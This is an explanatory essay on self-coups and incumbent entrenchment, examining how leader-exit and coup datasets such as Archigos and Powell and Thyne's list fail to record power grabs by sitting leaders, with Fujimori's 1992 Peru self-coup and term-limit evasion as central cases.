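# Self-coups and incumbent entrenchment: power grabs that leader-exit data do not record

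## Why leader-exit records miss a leader who seizes power and stays

A self-coup, often called by its Spanish name, *autogolpe*, is a sudden, illegal move by a sitting executive to disable other branches of government or to keep or widen power. The standard example is Peru, where Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990, closed Congress with the army's backing in April 1992, and governed until November 2000. In an ordinary coup, soldiers or other state elites try to remove the leader, and if they succeed, someone else takes over. After a successful self-coup, the leader stays in office and fewer people are able to stop them.

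Much of political scientists' data on leaders is organized around when they enter and leave office. This works well for many purposes, but it misses cases where a leader already in office seizes more power and stays. The omission matters to anyone who uses history to judge who is likely to seize power, which now includes people who work on AI governance. They disagree about whether advanced AI would mostly help incumbents entrench themselves or mostly help others take power, and history is one of the few sources for a base rate.

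### One record per spell in office

Leader-exit data hold one record for each leader's time in office, coded by how the leader entered and left. The best-known dataset is Archigos. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) describes it as a list of the effective leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. The current version extends to the end of 2015 and includes almost 900 pages of notes on individual cases. Newer projects include a collection of leader-survival data that starts in 1789, documented in *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025).

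Archigos records one leader at a time for each state. Earlier datasets sometimes listed two leaders for a country at once, or none, and Goemans and colleagues wanted an unbroken sequence. They record the prime minister in parliamentary systems, the president in presidential and mixed systems, and usually the party chairman in communist states. If someone else actually holds power, they record that person instead. Rafael Trujillo did not formally hold the presidency of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942, but he continued to run the country, so they record him as its leader for those years too.

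The record gives the start date, end date, manner of entry and manner of exit for every spell in office. Entry can be regular (by the country's prevailing rules and norms), irregular (by a coup, for instance) or imposed by a foreign state. Exit can be regular, irregular, by direct removal by another state, or by natural death. Retirement, term limits and electoral defeat all count as regular exits. An exit is irregular when somebody removes the leader against explicit rules and established conventions, usually by force or the threat of it. For irregular exits after 1918, a more detailed code shows who removed the leader, such as protesters, rebels, soldiers, a foreign power or a lone assassin. Another field shows whether the leader was exiled, was imprisoned or died within a year of the exit.

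These records cover who holds power, when they took it, and how their tenure ended, but no field measures how much power the leader has. Goemans and colleagues took care to identify the real ruler, as with Trujillo, but that does not help here because the real ruler does not change in a self-coup.

### Fujimori's record

The documentation for an R edition of *Archigos* describes 3,409 records, one of which covers Fujimori's tenure from July 1990 to November 2000. His entry is coded as regular because he won an election. The record has no entry for his self-coup in April 1992. It also has none for his re-election in 1995, because *Archigos* treats an unbroken tenure as one spell, however many terms it contains.

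The yearly data does not show Peru's 1992 self-coup either. The same R edition of *Archigos* includes a yearly summary with 14,707 rows. Each row has a flag for a change of leader, a flag for an irregular change, a count of the leaders who held office that year, and identifiers for the leaders in office on 1 January and 31 December. For Peru in 1992, those fields must show no change, no irregular change, one leader, and the same identifier on both dates. The row for 1991 has the same values.

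Fujimori fled to Japan in 2000 amid a corruption scandal and tried to resign from there. Carrión, in *The Fujimori Legacy*, treats the resignation of November 2000 as the end of his rule. According to the Wikipedia biography *Alberto Fujimori*, Congress rejected the resignation and chose to remove him by impeachment instead. This should make little difference to the coding, because resignation and impeachment both follow the country's own procedures and so point to a regular exit under the rules that Goemans and colleagues set out. Only the field for what happened to the leader afterward is likely to give any sign of something unusual. Fujimori stayed abroad until his arrest in Chile in 2005, which fits the category of exile.

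So the record shows an elected president who served for a little over ten years, left office according to the rules and went abroad. The length of his tenure may be a reason to look closer at the case, but it cannot show that he seized power, or when. Ten years is about five times the median spell of 729 days that Goemans and colleagues report, but the top five percent of leaders stay for more than 16 years, and many long-serving leaders never closed a legislature.

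A successful coup, by contrast, usually appears in Archigos as an irregular exit for the old leader and an irregular entry for the new one. Using the entry data, Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who came to power irregularly are over three times more likely to lose it irregularly. Such a comparison groups Fujimori with the leaders who entered by the rules, although from 1992 he ruled on terms he had imposed by force.

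### The same gap in lists of coups

Coup data that follow the most widely used definition also leave out April 1992. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. Because the sitting executive is by definition the target, that person cannot also be the perpetrator.

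Powell and Thyne arrived at this wording by reviewing 14 earlier datasets, which together listed 2,141 possible coups from 1950 to 2006. Where the sources did not settle a case, they checked newspapers and other historical accounts. They discarded about 800 candidates, including 52 self-coups, which they excluded because the leader himself made the attempt. Their example is Khaled el-Azm, who became premier of Syria in 1962 with a vote of confidence from the assembly, then quickly dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. They count neither step as a coup, since he took office constitutionally and already held it when he tried to take extraconstitutional control.

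The figure of 52 covers the self-coups that appeared in 14 sources, which were mostly compiled to record other events. Only a few of these sources used definitions broad enough to include self-coups, so the figure is not a count of all self-coups worldwide.

The rule also excludes some events carried out by soldiers. In December 1964 military leaders in South Vietnam dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested politicians. Powell and Thyne do not count this event because President Phan Khac Suu stayed in place. They explain that they call a discarded event "false" only because it falls outside their definition, and that most of these events fit what the original compilers had set out to collect.

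Powell and Thyne still maintain the list under the same definition. In August 2026 they provisionally entered a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August, with the outcome to follow within a week. If Niger's leader had closed the legislature that day instead, they would have had nothing to enter. Zhu Qi writes in the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* that most scholars accept this definition, and that it assumes the perpetrators are elites inside the existing power structure, the incumbent is the victim, and the aim is complete removal.

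Lists derived from Powell and Thyne's rest on the same assumption and sometimes apply it more strictly. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) covers coups in autocracies from 1970 to 2006. Under its definition, a coup must target the regime leader and involve at least one plotter serving in the military or security forces. It succeeds only if the leader loses power during the event. The appendix lists 78 successful coups, each with a country, a date and the name of the leader who fell. One is Juan María Bordaberry of Uruguay, whom the army removed in June 1976. Bordaberry had dissolved the country's parliament with military backing in June 1973, but the list has no Uruguayan entry for that year.

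Such a list can even record an incumbent's own power grab as a coup attempt against the incumbent. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because governments have reasons to invent plots, which they can use to justify emergency rule and the arrest of rivals. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* adds a marker for staged attempts, which applies when the only evidence for a coup comes from the leader and opponents accuse the leader of having arranged it. Researchers can use the marker to drop these cases as false coups, but it does not record what the leader may have been doing.

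### Why a successful seizure counts as survival

Researchers usually analyse leader-exit data with survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. For each spell in office, they record the time *t* for which the leader was observed and whether the leader left within that time. If a leader is still in office when observation ends, the spell is right-censored, meaning that the researcher knows the tenure lasted at least *t* but not its full length. The calculation uses the probability of leaving at *t* for an observed exit and the probability of lasting beyond *t* for a censored spell.

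If Archigos had stopped in 1995, Fujimori's spell would have been censored, five years long and still running, and would have included his 1992 seizure of power. Extending the data to 2015 adds his exit, but that came eight years after the seizure and by a different route. In both versions, the method treats the years after April 1992 as ordinary survival, in which he was at risk of removal but stayed in office.

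Suppose that ten presidents attempt self-coups. Six succeed and stay in office, so exit data have no entry for them. The other four lose office within days. A researcher with only exit data will find four removals and no seizures. Even after learning that each removal followed a self-coup, the researcher will conclude that self-coups always fail, when six of the ten succeeded.

Successful self-coups also lower the estimated risk of removal. Suppose all ten invented attempts came at the end of each president's second year, and the six winners stayed for another eight years. That gives 20 leader-years before the attempts and 48 after them. With four removals in those 68 leader-years, the rate is about 5.9 per 100. If the six had instead left at the end of a five-year term, there would have been 38 leader-years and a rate of about 10.5. Their staying on therefore cuts the measured risk by more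 than two fifths. The lower rate correctly describes how safe leaders are in their jobs, but it doesn't show that the constitutional order is more secure.

Even the four failures may not be recorded as irregular exits. In December 2022 Pedro Castillo, then president of Peru, announced that he was dissolving Congress, and he lost office the same day. Congress impeached him, according to the Trinidad Tribune, and his vice-president, Dina Boluarte, succeeded him. Archigos ends too early to include Castillo, but under its rules his exit and Boluarte's entry would both look regular. If legislatures impeached three of the four losers in the invented example, the data would hold three regular exits and one irregular one, and only the irregular one would suggest a breach of the rules. Leader-exit data therefore hold less evidence of self-coups in countries whose institutions are better at stopping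 them lawfully.

Zhu Qi's *Leadership Transitions and Survival* puts the number of irregular exits in Archigos between 1945 and 2015 at about 145, more than half of them coups. In every one of those cases, a leader lost power. Anyone who used them to count the period's power grabs would conclude that incumbents are always the victims, but that result would be a bias created by how the records are built.

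### What exit data do well, and what they leave out

Goemans and colleagues built Archigos to study how leaders lose office and what happens to them afterwards, and it has still been very useful for that. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) objected to many scholars' assumption that leaders choose policies simply to stay in office for as long as possible, because it treats every way of losing office as equally bad. About 8 percent of leaders who left in a regular manner suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 percent of those who left irregularly.

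According to the diversionary theory of war, leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad to save their positions, but decades of tests had given mixed results. Distinguishing the two kinds of exit helped explain why. Goemans found that international conflict significantly affects the risk of irregular removal but barely affects the risk of regular removal, so the theory's logic holds only for leaders who fear being overthrown. Such research needs an accurate date and an unambiguous code for each exit, and including self-coups, which are not exits, would make the codes less clear.

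Goemans and colleagues argue that leader data can identify political change inside autocracies that measures of democratic institutions miss. This is true when the change brings in a new ruler, but leader data don't show the change when institutions fall and the old ruler stays.

Because irregular removal often ends in exile, prison or death, a leader who fears it has a strong reason to disable whoever might carry it out. Goemans argues that leaders may design policy around how they expect to lose office, and a self-coup is at least as good an example as a foreign war. Exit data can therefore help explain why an incumbent would want to seize power, even though they do not record the seizure.

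Filling this gap requires adding a different kind of record. The maintainers of *Archigos* have said that future versions will include information on term limits, which would help identify leaders who outstay them. Other projects already code events instead of exits, including the one documented in Democratic Erosion's *DEED ACE Codebook* (2025). But coders need a definition of the missing event, and scholars disagree on what it is. Some look for a sudden and illegal act by the executive, such as closing the legislature by decree, which is a self-coup in the strict sense. Zhu Qi looks for an overstay, in which an incumbent extends their tenure beyond the limit that applied when they took office. Others study incumbent takeover as a process that can run for years through largely legal steps, in which case there may be no single date to code.

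## The view that a self-coup is a sudden, illegal act

On the strictest view, a self-coup is a single illegal act on a specific date, and Peru in April 1992 is the model case. The details of that case matter because each competing definition includes only some of them.

### Peru, from April 1992 to the new constitution

When Fujimori took office in 1990, Peru faced hyperinflation and an insurgency by the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. His party held only a handful of seats in Congress. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) write in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* that he could still have passed laws by building coalitions, but was not inclined to do so. They cite Gretchen Helmke's argument that presidents have the strongest incentive to attempt a self-coup when their party is in the minority and cannot form a majority with others.

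Congress often cooperated with Fujimori before the 1992 coup. In his first two years it granted him legislative powers fifteen times, and he used them to enact 158 laws. But it resisted his austerity measures and, in 1992, decrees that would have given him extraordinary powers against terrorism. Pion-Berlin and colleagues treat the dispute over these decrees as the trigger. However, officers had drafted a plan for a coup in the late 1980s, and according to other accounts the armed forces spent about two years preparing the 1992 operation with Fujimori's compliance. If those accounts are right, the coup was sudden only in its execution.

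On the night of Sunday 5 April, Fujimori announced on television that he was "temporarily dissolving" Congress and "reorganizing" the judiciary. The army surrounded the Congress building with tanks and kept legislators out. When a group of senators tried to hold a session anyway, security forces tear-gassed them. Soldiers detained leading opposition politicians, along with the journalist Gustavo Gorriti and the businessman Samuel Dyer. They also tried to arrest Alan García, a senator and Fujimori's predecessor as president, but he escaped and took asylum in Colombia. The military occupied newspapers and broadcasters for about forty hours from half past ten that night, and the government ordered every publication not to use the word "coup".

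Decree Law 25418 gave the self-coup a legal form. It dissolved Congress, transferred all legislative power to the executive and suspended much of the constitution. The constitution authorized none of this, so the decree's last article suspended every constitutional provision and legal norm that conflicted with the decree.

Members of Congress responded by using the constitutional procedure for removing a president. They voted Fujimori out and swore in Máximo San Román, the first vice-president, who had been abroad on 5 April and had not known about the plan. The prime minister and the minister of agriculture resigned, but the rest of the cabinet stayed. San Román had the better legal claim to the presidency, but the army stayed with Fujimori. Most of the public did not back San Román either, and he never controlled the state. The only poll that the government let the press publish put support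 for dissolving Congress at 71 percent, but that figure may be unreliable because the government controlled the news.

On 13 November a group of officers led by General Jaime Salinas Sedó tried to overthrow Fujimori and failed. If their effort went beyond a plot, it counts as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, unlike Fujimori's own move in April. Later that month Peruvians elected a Democratic Constitutional Congress to write a new constitution. Part of the opposition boycotted the vote, and Fujimori's supporters won a majority. The new constitution came into force in 1993, giving Fujimori a legal order of his own, under which he won another term in 1995.

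### What each definition requires

Maxwell Cameron's article *Self-Coups* (1998) compared Peru with Guatemala and Russia, where presidents moved against their legislatures in 1993. Pion-Berlin and colleagues draw on it to define a self-coup as an effort by a nation's chief executive to hold on to, consolidate or expand power by interfering with another branch of government or shutting it down.

They then list the attributes an attempt must have. It must be organized and illegal, the president or prime minister must initiate it, and it must involve coercion or the threat of it. It must also aim to suspend or impede a branch other than the executive in order to expand the executive's power or extend their rule.

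These requirements exclude several similar events besides the ordinary coup. Civilians outside the government initiate an insurrection. In a legislative coup, legislators circumvent the normal procedure to remove a president, so the president is the target rather than the attacker. The requirements of illegality and coercion exclude what Nancy Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which leaders weaken the checks on them step by step, often by legal means.

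Under this definition, the executive does not have to close any institution. Pion-Berlin and colleagues include Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, who entered the Legislative Assembly with 50 heavily armed soldiers and police because its members had delayed a loan for his security plan. He gave them a week to approve it. A few days later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat. The case does not fit neatly with their definition of a self-coup attempt as one that opponents quickly rebuff and after which the president must relinquish power. They count Bukele's attempt as a failure even though he stayed in office.

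The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, starts from a broader idea of a coup. In the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), its researchers define a coup as an organized effort either to remove the national executive suddenly and irregularly or to displace the authority of the highest levels of any branch of government. The second half of this definition is what lets self-coups in. An event must meet five conditions:

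- Some person or group initiated it.
- The target has meaningful control over national policy.
- There is a credible threat to the leaders' hold on power.
- The means are illegal or irregular.
- The effort is organized.

The Cline Center calls a self-coup an "auto-coup" and defines it as a coup by the chief executive already in office, who by illegal or extra-legal means takes on extraordinary powers, takes over those of other branches, or leaves another part of the government powerless. A president who illegally assumes emergency powers can therefore qualify without deploying troops or acting against the legislature.

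Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, defines self-coups as rapid moves by sitting leaders to "overthrow" their own governments and illegitimately maintain or extend power. In his account, self-coups differ from similar events because they are sudden and illegal and the incumbent takes a direct part. He acknowledges that they overlap with incumbent takeovers, which he defines as incremental and quasi-legal steps to amass power.

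The Center for Systemic Peace, whose data political scientists often use to study regime change, instead identifies auto-coups partly by their outcome. Its *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall 2019) lists them among events "not considered coup events". It defines an auto-coup as the subversion of the constitutional order by a ruling executive together with the imposition of an autocratic regime, and does not require the act to be sudden or forcible.

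| | Sudden? | Illegal? | Coercive? | Directed against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Yes, as opposed to incremental | Yes | Yes, or a threat of force | A branch other than the executive |
| Cline Center | Yes | Yes, or extra-legal | Not required | Another branch, or the legal limits on the executive's own powers |
| Goldsmith | Yes | Yes | Not in the definition | Institutions that check the leader |
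| Marshall and Marshall | Not required | Must subvert the constitutional order | Not required | The constitutional order, with autocracy as the result |

Peru in 1992 meets the definition in every row. Few other cases do, and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is a good test of how far the definitions diverge. Supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the building while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that this was a self-coup attempt because Trump instigated the attack to stay in power, with a crowd supplying the coercion that the army had supplied in Lima.

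The Cline Center's researchers took almost two years to reach a similar view. Two days after the attack, they found the evidence ambiguous on two of their five conditions. By 27 January they had concluded that the event met all five. In December 2022, after witnesses had testified under oath to a House of Representatives committee, they classified it as an attempted auto-coup because they now had credible evidence that Trump was actively involved. They also classified it as an attempted "dissident coup", their term for a coup started by a small group of discontented people.

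Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, think that "coup" fits the attack badly, because modern definitions require the target to be an incumbent, and that "self-coup" is perhaps more suitable. The Cline Center's definition, which they include in their survey of the field, is an exception. They report that Marshall and Marshall regard Trump's conduct after the election as an auto-coup. That label is hard to reconcile with the codebook's wording, since no autocratic regime followed and Biden took office two weeks later.

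### Why the counts run from 31 to 147

Goldsmith observed that scholars disagree even on where and when self-coups have happened. Using eight datasets and his own research, he counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. He excluded another 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria, so slightly looser criteria could raise the total substantially, to at most 237.

Marshall and Marshall's list has 39 entries for 1946 to 2018, a period of the same length. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found 31 self-coups in a version of the Cline Center's data that held 943 coups, attempts and conspiracies. Depending on the list, a researcher could estimate the base rate at about two self-coups a year or about one every two years. The difference comes mostly from the coding rules.

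The largest effect probably comes from how each team treats failed attempts. Marshall and Marshall list their cases under the label "adverse regime change", which their codebook elsewhere defines as a near-total collapse of central authority or a fall of at least six points in a country's Polity score, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. An attempt that collapses within days does not change the score. Of the three countries in Cameron's comparison, only Peru is on the list. The list omits Jorge Serrano's failed self-coup in Guatemala in 1993 and Boris Yeltsin's successful move against the Russian parliament that year.

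The same threshold excludes most self-coups by dictators, because a regime that already scores −5 or lower cannot fall by six points, however many institutions its ruler abolishes. Pion-Berlin and colleagues, who apply no such test, place 21 of their cases under civilian or military dictatorships and only nine in democracies. Their own comparison uses only the nine, because they consider a rubber-stamp legislature too weak to be a significant target.

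(Their percentages do not quite match their total. They give the dictatorships' share as 63 percent, but 21 of 31 would be 68. A total of 33 fits better, and that may be what they used, since their comparison includes El Salvador in 2020 and the United States in 2021, both too late for the Cline data, which then ended in 2019.)

Lists also disagree about dates, so anyone who matches them by country and year will count some seizures twice and fail to match others. Marshall and Marshall date Uruguay's auto-coup to November 1971, the month of the election that brought Bordaberry to power, although he dissolved parliament in June 1973. They date Ferdinand Marcos's in the Philippines to November 1969, when he won re-election, rather than September 1972, when he imposed martial law. They date Turkey's to August 2014, when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan moved from prime minister to president by election.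 These dates suggest that Marshall and Marshall were recording the start of a slide into autocracy, whereas Goldsmith was looking for what he calls a flashpoint.

The count also depends on the judgement of individual coders. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reached 31 only after recoding some cases that the Cline Center had labelled auto-coups but that looked to them more like ordinary coups. The dataset they drew from has since grown by 218 events. The current version of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* holds 1,161 events up to early 2026, of which 472 are realized coups, 408 are attempts and 281 are conspiracies.

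According to its version history, the Cline Center took 66 of its additions from the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Those events originally included 52 self-coups, so some of the additions may well be self-coups. Another 47 came from Colpus, a dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) built in *The Varieties of Coups D’état* to record who carries out coups and what they want. Colpus separates coups that only reshuffle the leadership from coups that change the regime. Because this distinction is based on aims, it does not in itself produce a count of self-coups.

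Another widely repeated count is 148 self-coup attempts since 1946, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. It can be traced to a *Washington Post* article by David Nakamura from 5 January 2021, the day before the Capitol attack. Some later versions give the period as 1946 to 2022, which an article from January 2021 cannot have covered.

The newspaper's figure of 148 attempts probably does little to confirm Goldsmith's 147. The two figures cover different years, and the newspaper reported its figure without the case list and coding rules needed to check it. The two counts may not be independent, because Goldsmith built his list largely from existing datasets and the newspaper's figure may derive from one of these. The split by regime is more interesting, with about three quarters of attempts in autocracies, close to the proportion that Pion-Berlin and colleagues found. But the 38 cases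 in democracies are about four times their nine. Goldsmith's figure is the better choice for a base rate because he states his criteria and counts the near misses separately.

### What a dated, illegal act makes possible

The case for the strict definition is largely practical. A sudden act has a date, so a researcher can compare the years before and after it, check what the army or the courts did that week, and match the event to yearly data on the economy or elections. Goldsmith records the perpetrator, target, method and flashpoint date of each event. A slow erosion of checks has no such date, so two careful coders could place its beginning years apart.

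In his own analysis of foreign aid, for example, he found that after a self-coup, more international economic aid tends to go with a lower probability that the country will hold competitive elections. The pattern is different after ordinary coups. One possible explanation is that a leader who has just disabled the legislature is still running the same government, and aid helps keep it going, whereas officers who have just seized power need recognition and may have to promise elections to get it.

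Goldsmith calls the analysis illustrative, and it should be treated as no more than that. Donors choose whom to fund, and they may keep funding a strategically useful leader who was never going to allow a fair vote, in which case the aid did not cause the outcome. Donors can also change course quickly. The United States, Germany and Spain suspended all but humanitarian aid to Peru after 5 April, and international lenders delayed their loans. Two weeks later the George H. W. Bush administration recognized Fujimori as Peru's legitimate leader, partly because it feared what the Shining Path might do if the state grew weaker.

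Requiring illegality has a different advantage, as it leaves less room for partisan judgement. Almost every government's opponents accuse it of grabbing power, but relatively few governments issue a decree that has to suspend the constitution to take effect. Peru's courts eventually treated the events of April 1992 as crimes. In 2007 the Supreme Court sentenced ten former officials for their part, including the then interior minister, who received ten years. Fujimori's conviction in 2009 covered the kidnapping of Gorriti and Dyer. A coder who relies on such rulings does not need to decide whether Fujimori was a good president or whether Congress had provoked him.

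The strict definition also keeps self-coups comparable with ordinary coups. Both have a perpetrator, a target, a method and an outcome that is usually known within days or weeks, so researchers can ask the same questions about both, such as how often the army's support is decisive.

Treating the self-coup as a kind of coup restores an older usage. Powell and colleagues trace the word "coup" to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 applied it to bold and extraordinary acts by princes, outside the common law and supposedly for the general good. After the French Revolution, people began to use it for acts against rulers as well as acts by them. Napoleon III's dissolution of the National Assembly in December 1851 was a coup in this sense and today would count as a self-coup. During the Cold War, when soldiers were overthrowing governments across several continents, scholars narrowed the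 term to fit those cases.

According to Powell and colleagues, the narrow modern usage has also drawn attention away from events that only just miss the definition, although it has helped researchers separate the causes of coups from those of revolts and civil wars. In the same forum, Mwita Chacha finds a similar imbalance in the African Union, which has rules against unconstitutional changes of government. The organization seems to have made some progress in stigmatizing coups against incumbents, but it has paid little attention to incumbents who keep power unconstitutionally. A clear, dated definition of the self-coup would at least make these cases harder to ignore.

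### When a court or a parliament agrees

The main difficulty is the word "illegal". The courts and the legislature decide whether an act is illegal, and these are the bodies an incumbent has most reason to capture.

President Ghulam Ishaq Khan of Pakistan used powers under the Eighth Amendment to dissolve parliament and dismiss Benazir Bhutto's government in August 1990, and new elections followed. In April 1993, with the army's backing, he dissolved parliament again and removed Nawaz Sharif's government. As Marshall and Marshall recount, the Supreme Court ruled the second order unconstitutional and restored the government. A coder who follows the courts would have to treat the second dissolution as a breach and the first as lawful, even though Khan used the same powers both times.

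The 1993 ruling depended on judges who were willing to rule against the president. A leader who replaces the judges first can expect a favorable ruling, and the power grab then falls outside the strict definition. Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe several such routes. An executive can have a party majority pass laws that remove safeguards, use a legally declared state of emergency to get around the legislature, or call a referendum to elect an assembly that rewrites the constitution. The researchers accept that these measures may achieve the same results as a self-coup, but exclude them because the procedure is different.

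Fujimori's career shows the difference between lawful and illegal ways of gaining power. He acted lawfully when he issued 158 laws with Congress's permission. If Congress had also approved the emergency decrees in 1992, he would have gained much of what he wanted, and there would have been no self-coup to record. If a friendly court had then allowed him to call a constituent assembly, he might have obtained something like the 1993 constitution without military force.

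Cases in which a legislature consents under pressure are harder still to classify. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Lists of self-coups often include this event, even though parliament granted the power by statute. Coders who include it have to argue that intimidation and the arrest of opposition deputies made the vote worthless. They may well be right, but they are then judging whether the consent was genuine, and the strict definition was appealing because it kept such judgements to a minimum. Looser wording, such as the Cline Center's "extra-legal" or Goldsmith's "illegitimately", covers more of these cases but leaves more to the coder's judgement.

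Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba, in the forum by Powell and colleagues, propose classifying violations of the public's will over who holds executive power by whether they remove a president or keep one in place, and then by whether the means are ostensibly constitutional. Fujimori's self-coup kept a president in power by unconstitutional means. A leader who stays in power with a court's approval falls into the neighbouring category, which the strict definition excludes. The scheme usefully includes such leaders without calling what they do a coup.

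The omission also skews the sample. As Pion-Berlin and colleagues point out, an executive who can get what they want through deals, decrees or a compliant majority has little reason to risk a self-coup. Leaders who attempt one are disproportionately those who have failed to get their way lawfully. Fujimori had only a handful of seats, Serrano faced a corruption investigation, and Abdurrahman Wahid of Indonesia declared a state of emergency in 2001 when impeachment proceedings against him were already under way. A dataset of sudden, illegal acts therefore overrepresents incumbents in trouble and mostly misses those with a loyal party and a friendly court, who may be more dangerous.

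## The view that the decisive breach is staying past the legal term

Most incumbents with a loyal party and a friendly court still face one obstacle, the date on which the constitution requires them to leave. In the thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu Qi defines an overstay, or "autocoup", as staying in power past that date by extra-constitutional means. The definition nevertheless covers many leaders who never deployed soldiers.

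### Why tenure rather than power

Zhu defines an autocoup by contrast with an ordinary coup, which cuts a leader's tenure short. Soldiers who depose a president need not change the powers of the office, and a legislature that reduces a president's powers but leaves him in place has not staged a coup. Zhu therefore argues that an autocoup, as the opposite of a coup, should mean staying in office past the legal term. On this reasoning, a president who takes over the legislature's powers but leaves on schedule has engaged in executive aggrandizement but has not staged an autocoup.

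Zhu also argues that a leader who grabs power is usually preparing to stay, since it would be irrational to amass powers only to hand them to a successor with different interests. This is the weakest part of the case, because a president may want decree powers to fight an insurgency, force through an economic programme or stop a corruption investigation, and may get full use of them before the term ends.

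A better argument for this view is that overstaying is easier to measure. Maxwell Cameron's definition of a self-coup refers to a political system with "broader executive power", and two careful coders can disagree about how much broader is enough. But the maximum term is usually in the constitution on the day a leader takes office, so a coder can compare it with the day the leader leaves without deciding whether a captured court ruled honestly.

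### How often leaders try to outstay their limits

In earlier legal scholarship, Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, also measure a leader's stay against the original maximum. They are less troubled by overstays than Zhu, who rejects the word "overstay" because it does not suggest anything unlawful. They argue that term limits work best as default rules, which an executive with enough political support may overcome by amending the constitution. They also found that executives in consolidated democracies observe their limits remarkably often.

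In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onward. About a third of those who reached the end of their prescribed term tried to stay, or about half when the strongest democracies are excluded. None of those who tried simply ignored the constitution, although nine leaders had done so between 1870 and 1993. A list of sudden, illegal acts would therefore miss most or all of these attempts.

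About two thirds of the attempts involved a constitutional amendment. Forty percent of those failed, mostly because of popular resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. Other methods attracted less attention and usually worked better. Presidents who wrote a new constitution and claimed that it reset their term count succeeded every time, and those who asked a court to reinterpret the limit failed only once. The exception was handing the office to a controllable successor, and two thirds of these attempts failed.

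Many legal scholars had hoped that courts would enforce term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that had stopped a president, Colombia's, which blocked Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term in 2010. Niger's constitutional court tried to do the same but failed. A court helped in 30 percent of the cases in which the president managed to stay. The survey begins just after a second case like Colombia's, in 1999, when Argentina's Supreme Court unanimously rejected Carlos Menem's attempt to restart his term count.

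### What Zhu counts

The dataset in *Leadership Transitions and Survival* holds 83 attempts in 63 countries between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. That is a success rate of 77 percent, against about half for ordinary coups. Zhu sorts them by method, with examples such as these:

| Method | Example | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting re-election | Carlos Menem, Argentina, 1990s | 37 | 26 |
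| Abolishing term limits | Paul Biya, Cameroon, 2008 | 10 | 10 |
| Declaring the leader president for life | François Duvalier, Haiti, 1964 | 7 | 7 |
| Delaying elections | François Tombalbaye, Chad, 1960s | 5 | 5 |
| A one-time extension | Émile Lahoud, Lebanon, 2004 | 5 | 4 |
| Lengthening the term | David Dacko, Central African Republic, 1962 | 5 | 4 |
| Moving supreme authority to a new office | Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey, 2017 | 4 | 2 |
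| Refusing an election result | Donald Trump, United States, 2020 | 3 | 0 |
| Installing a figurehead | Vladimir Putin, Russia, 2008 | 3 | 3 |
| Cancelling elections | José Eduardo dos Santos, Angola | 3 | 3 |
| Rigging elections | A vote share above 90 percent | 1 | 0 |

Several methods succeeded in every recorded case, and Zhu concludes that success depends on the incumbent's control of the state rather than on how flagrant the breach is. The numbers are too small to be strong evidence, and for figureheads the coding rule guarantees the result. Zhu counts a figurehead only if Archigos still lists the old leader as the real ruler. Putin qualifies because he kept effective power as prime minister while Dmitry Medvedev held the presidency. A president whose chosen successor turns on him is therefore left out of the data, which probably explains why Zhu finds three successes out of three where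 Versteeg and colleagues found mostly failures.

The rule for rigged elections is crude. Zhu treats any election in which the incumbent wins more than 90 percent of the vote as a sign of an overstay, and cites Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, who has repeatedly won over 95 percent. The rule misses a leader who rigs an election but claims only 85 percent. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, for example, has often claimed more than 80 percent in elections that international observers did not consider free or fair. It is also unclear how far Zhu applied the rule, because the dataset's only case of rigging is listed as a failure and so cannot be Obiang, who kept winning.

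The totals also changed considerably between versions. The draft, *Autocoups Redefined* (Zhu 2024), listed 110 attempts and 87 successes under almost the same definition. Both versions draw heavily on a list of 279 incumbent takeovers by Alexander Baturo and Jakob Tolstrup, but the draft kept 95 of those cases and the final thesis kept 50. The success rate only fell from 79 to 77 percent, so it is more robust than the count. Some details in the final thesis still conflict. For example, the text describes Sukarno's 1963 attempt to become Indonesia's president for life as a failure, but the table shows no failures for that method.

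### Fujimori's second and third terms

Peru's 1979 constitution barred a president from immediate re-election, so Fujimori's legal term was due to end in July 1995. Closing Congress in April 1992 did not change that date, so Zhu codes an overstay only from the 1993 constitution, which allowed a second consecutive term. Fujimori won that term in April 1995.

The new constitution allowed two terms in a row, and he was now serving his second. His allies in Congress then passed a law of "authentic interpretation" that let him run again in 2000. They reasoned that his first term did not count because it had begun under the old constitution. Versteeg and colleagues found this restart argument in many later cases. The president won the 2000 election amid suspicions about its conduct, and his government collapsed within months.

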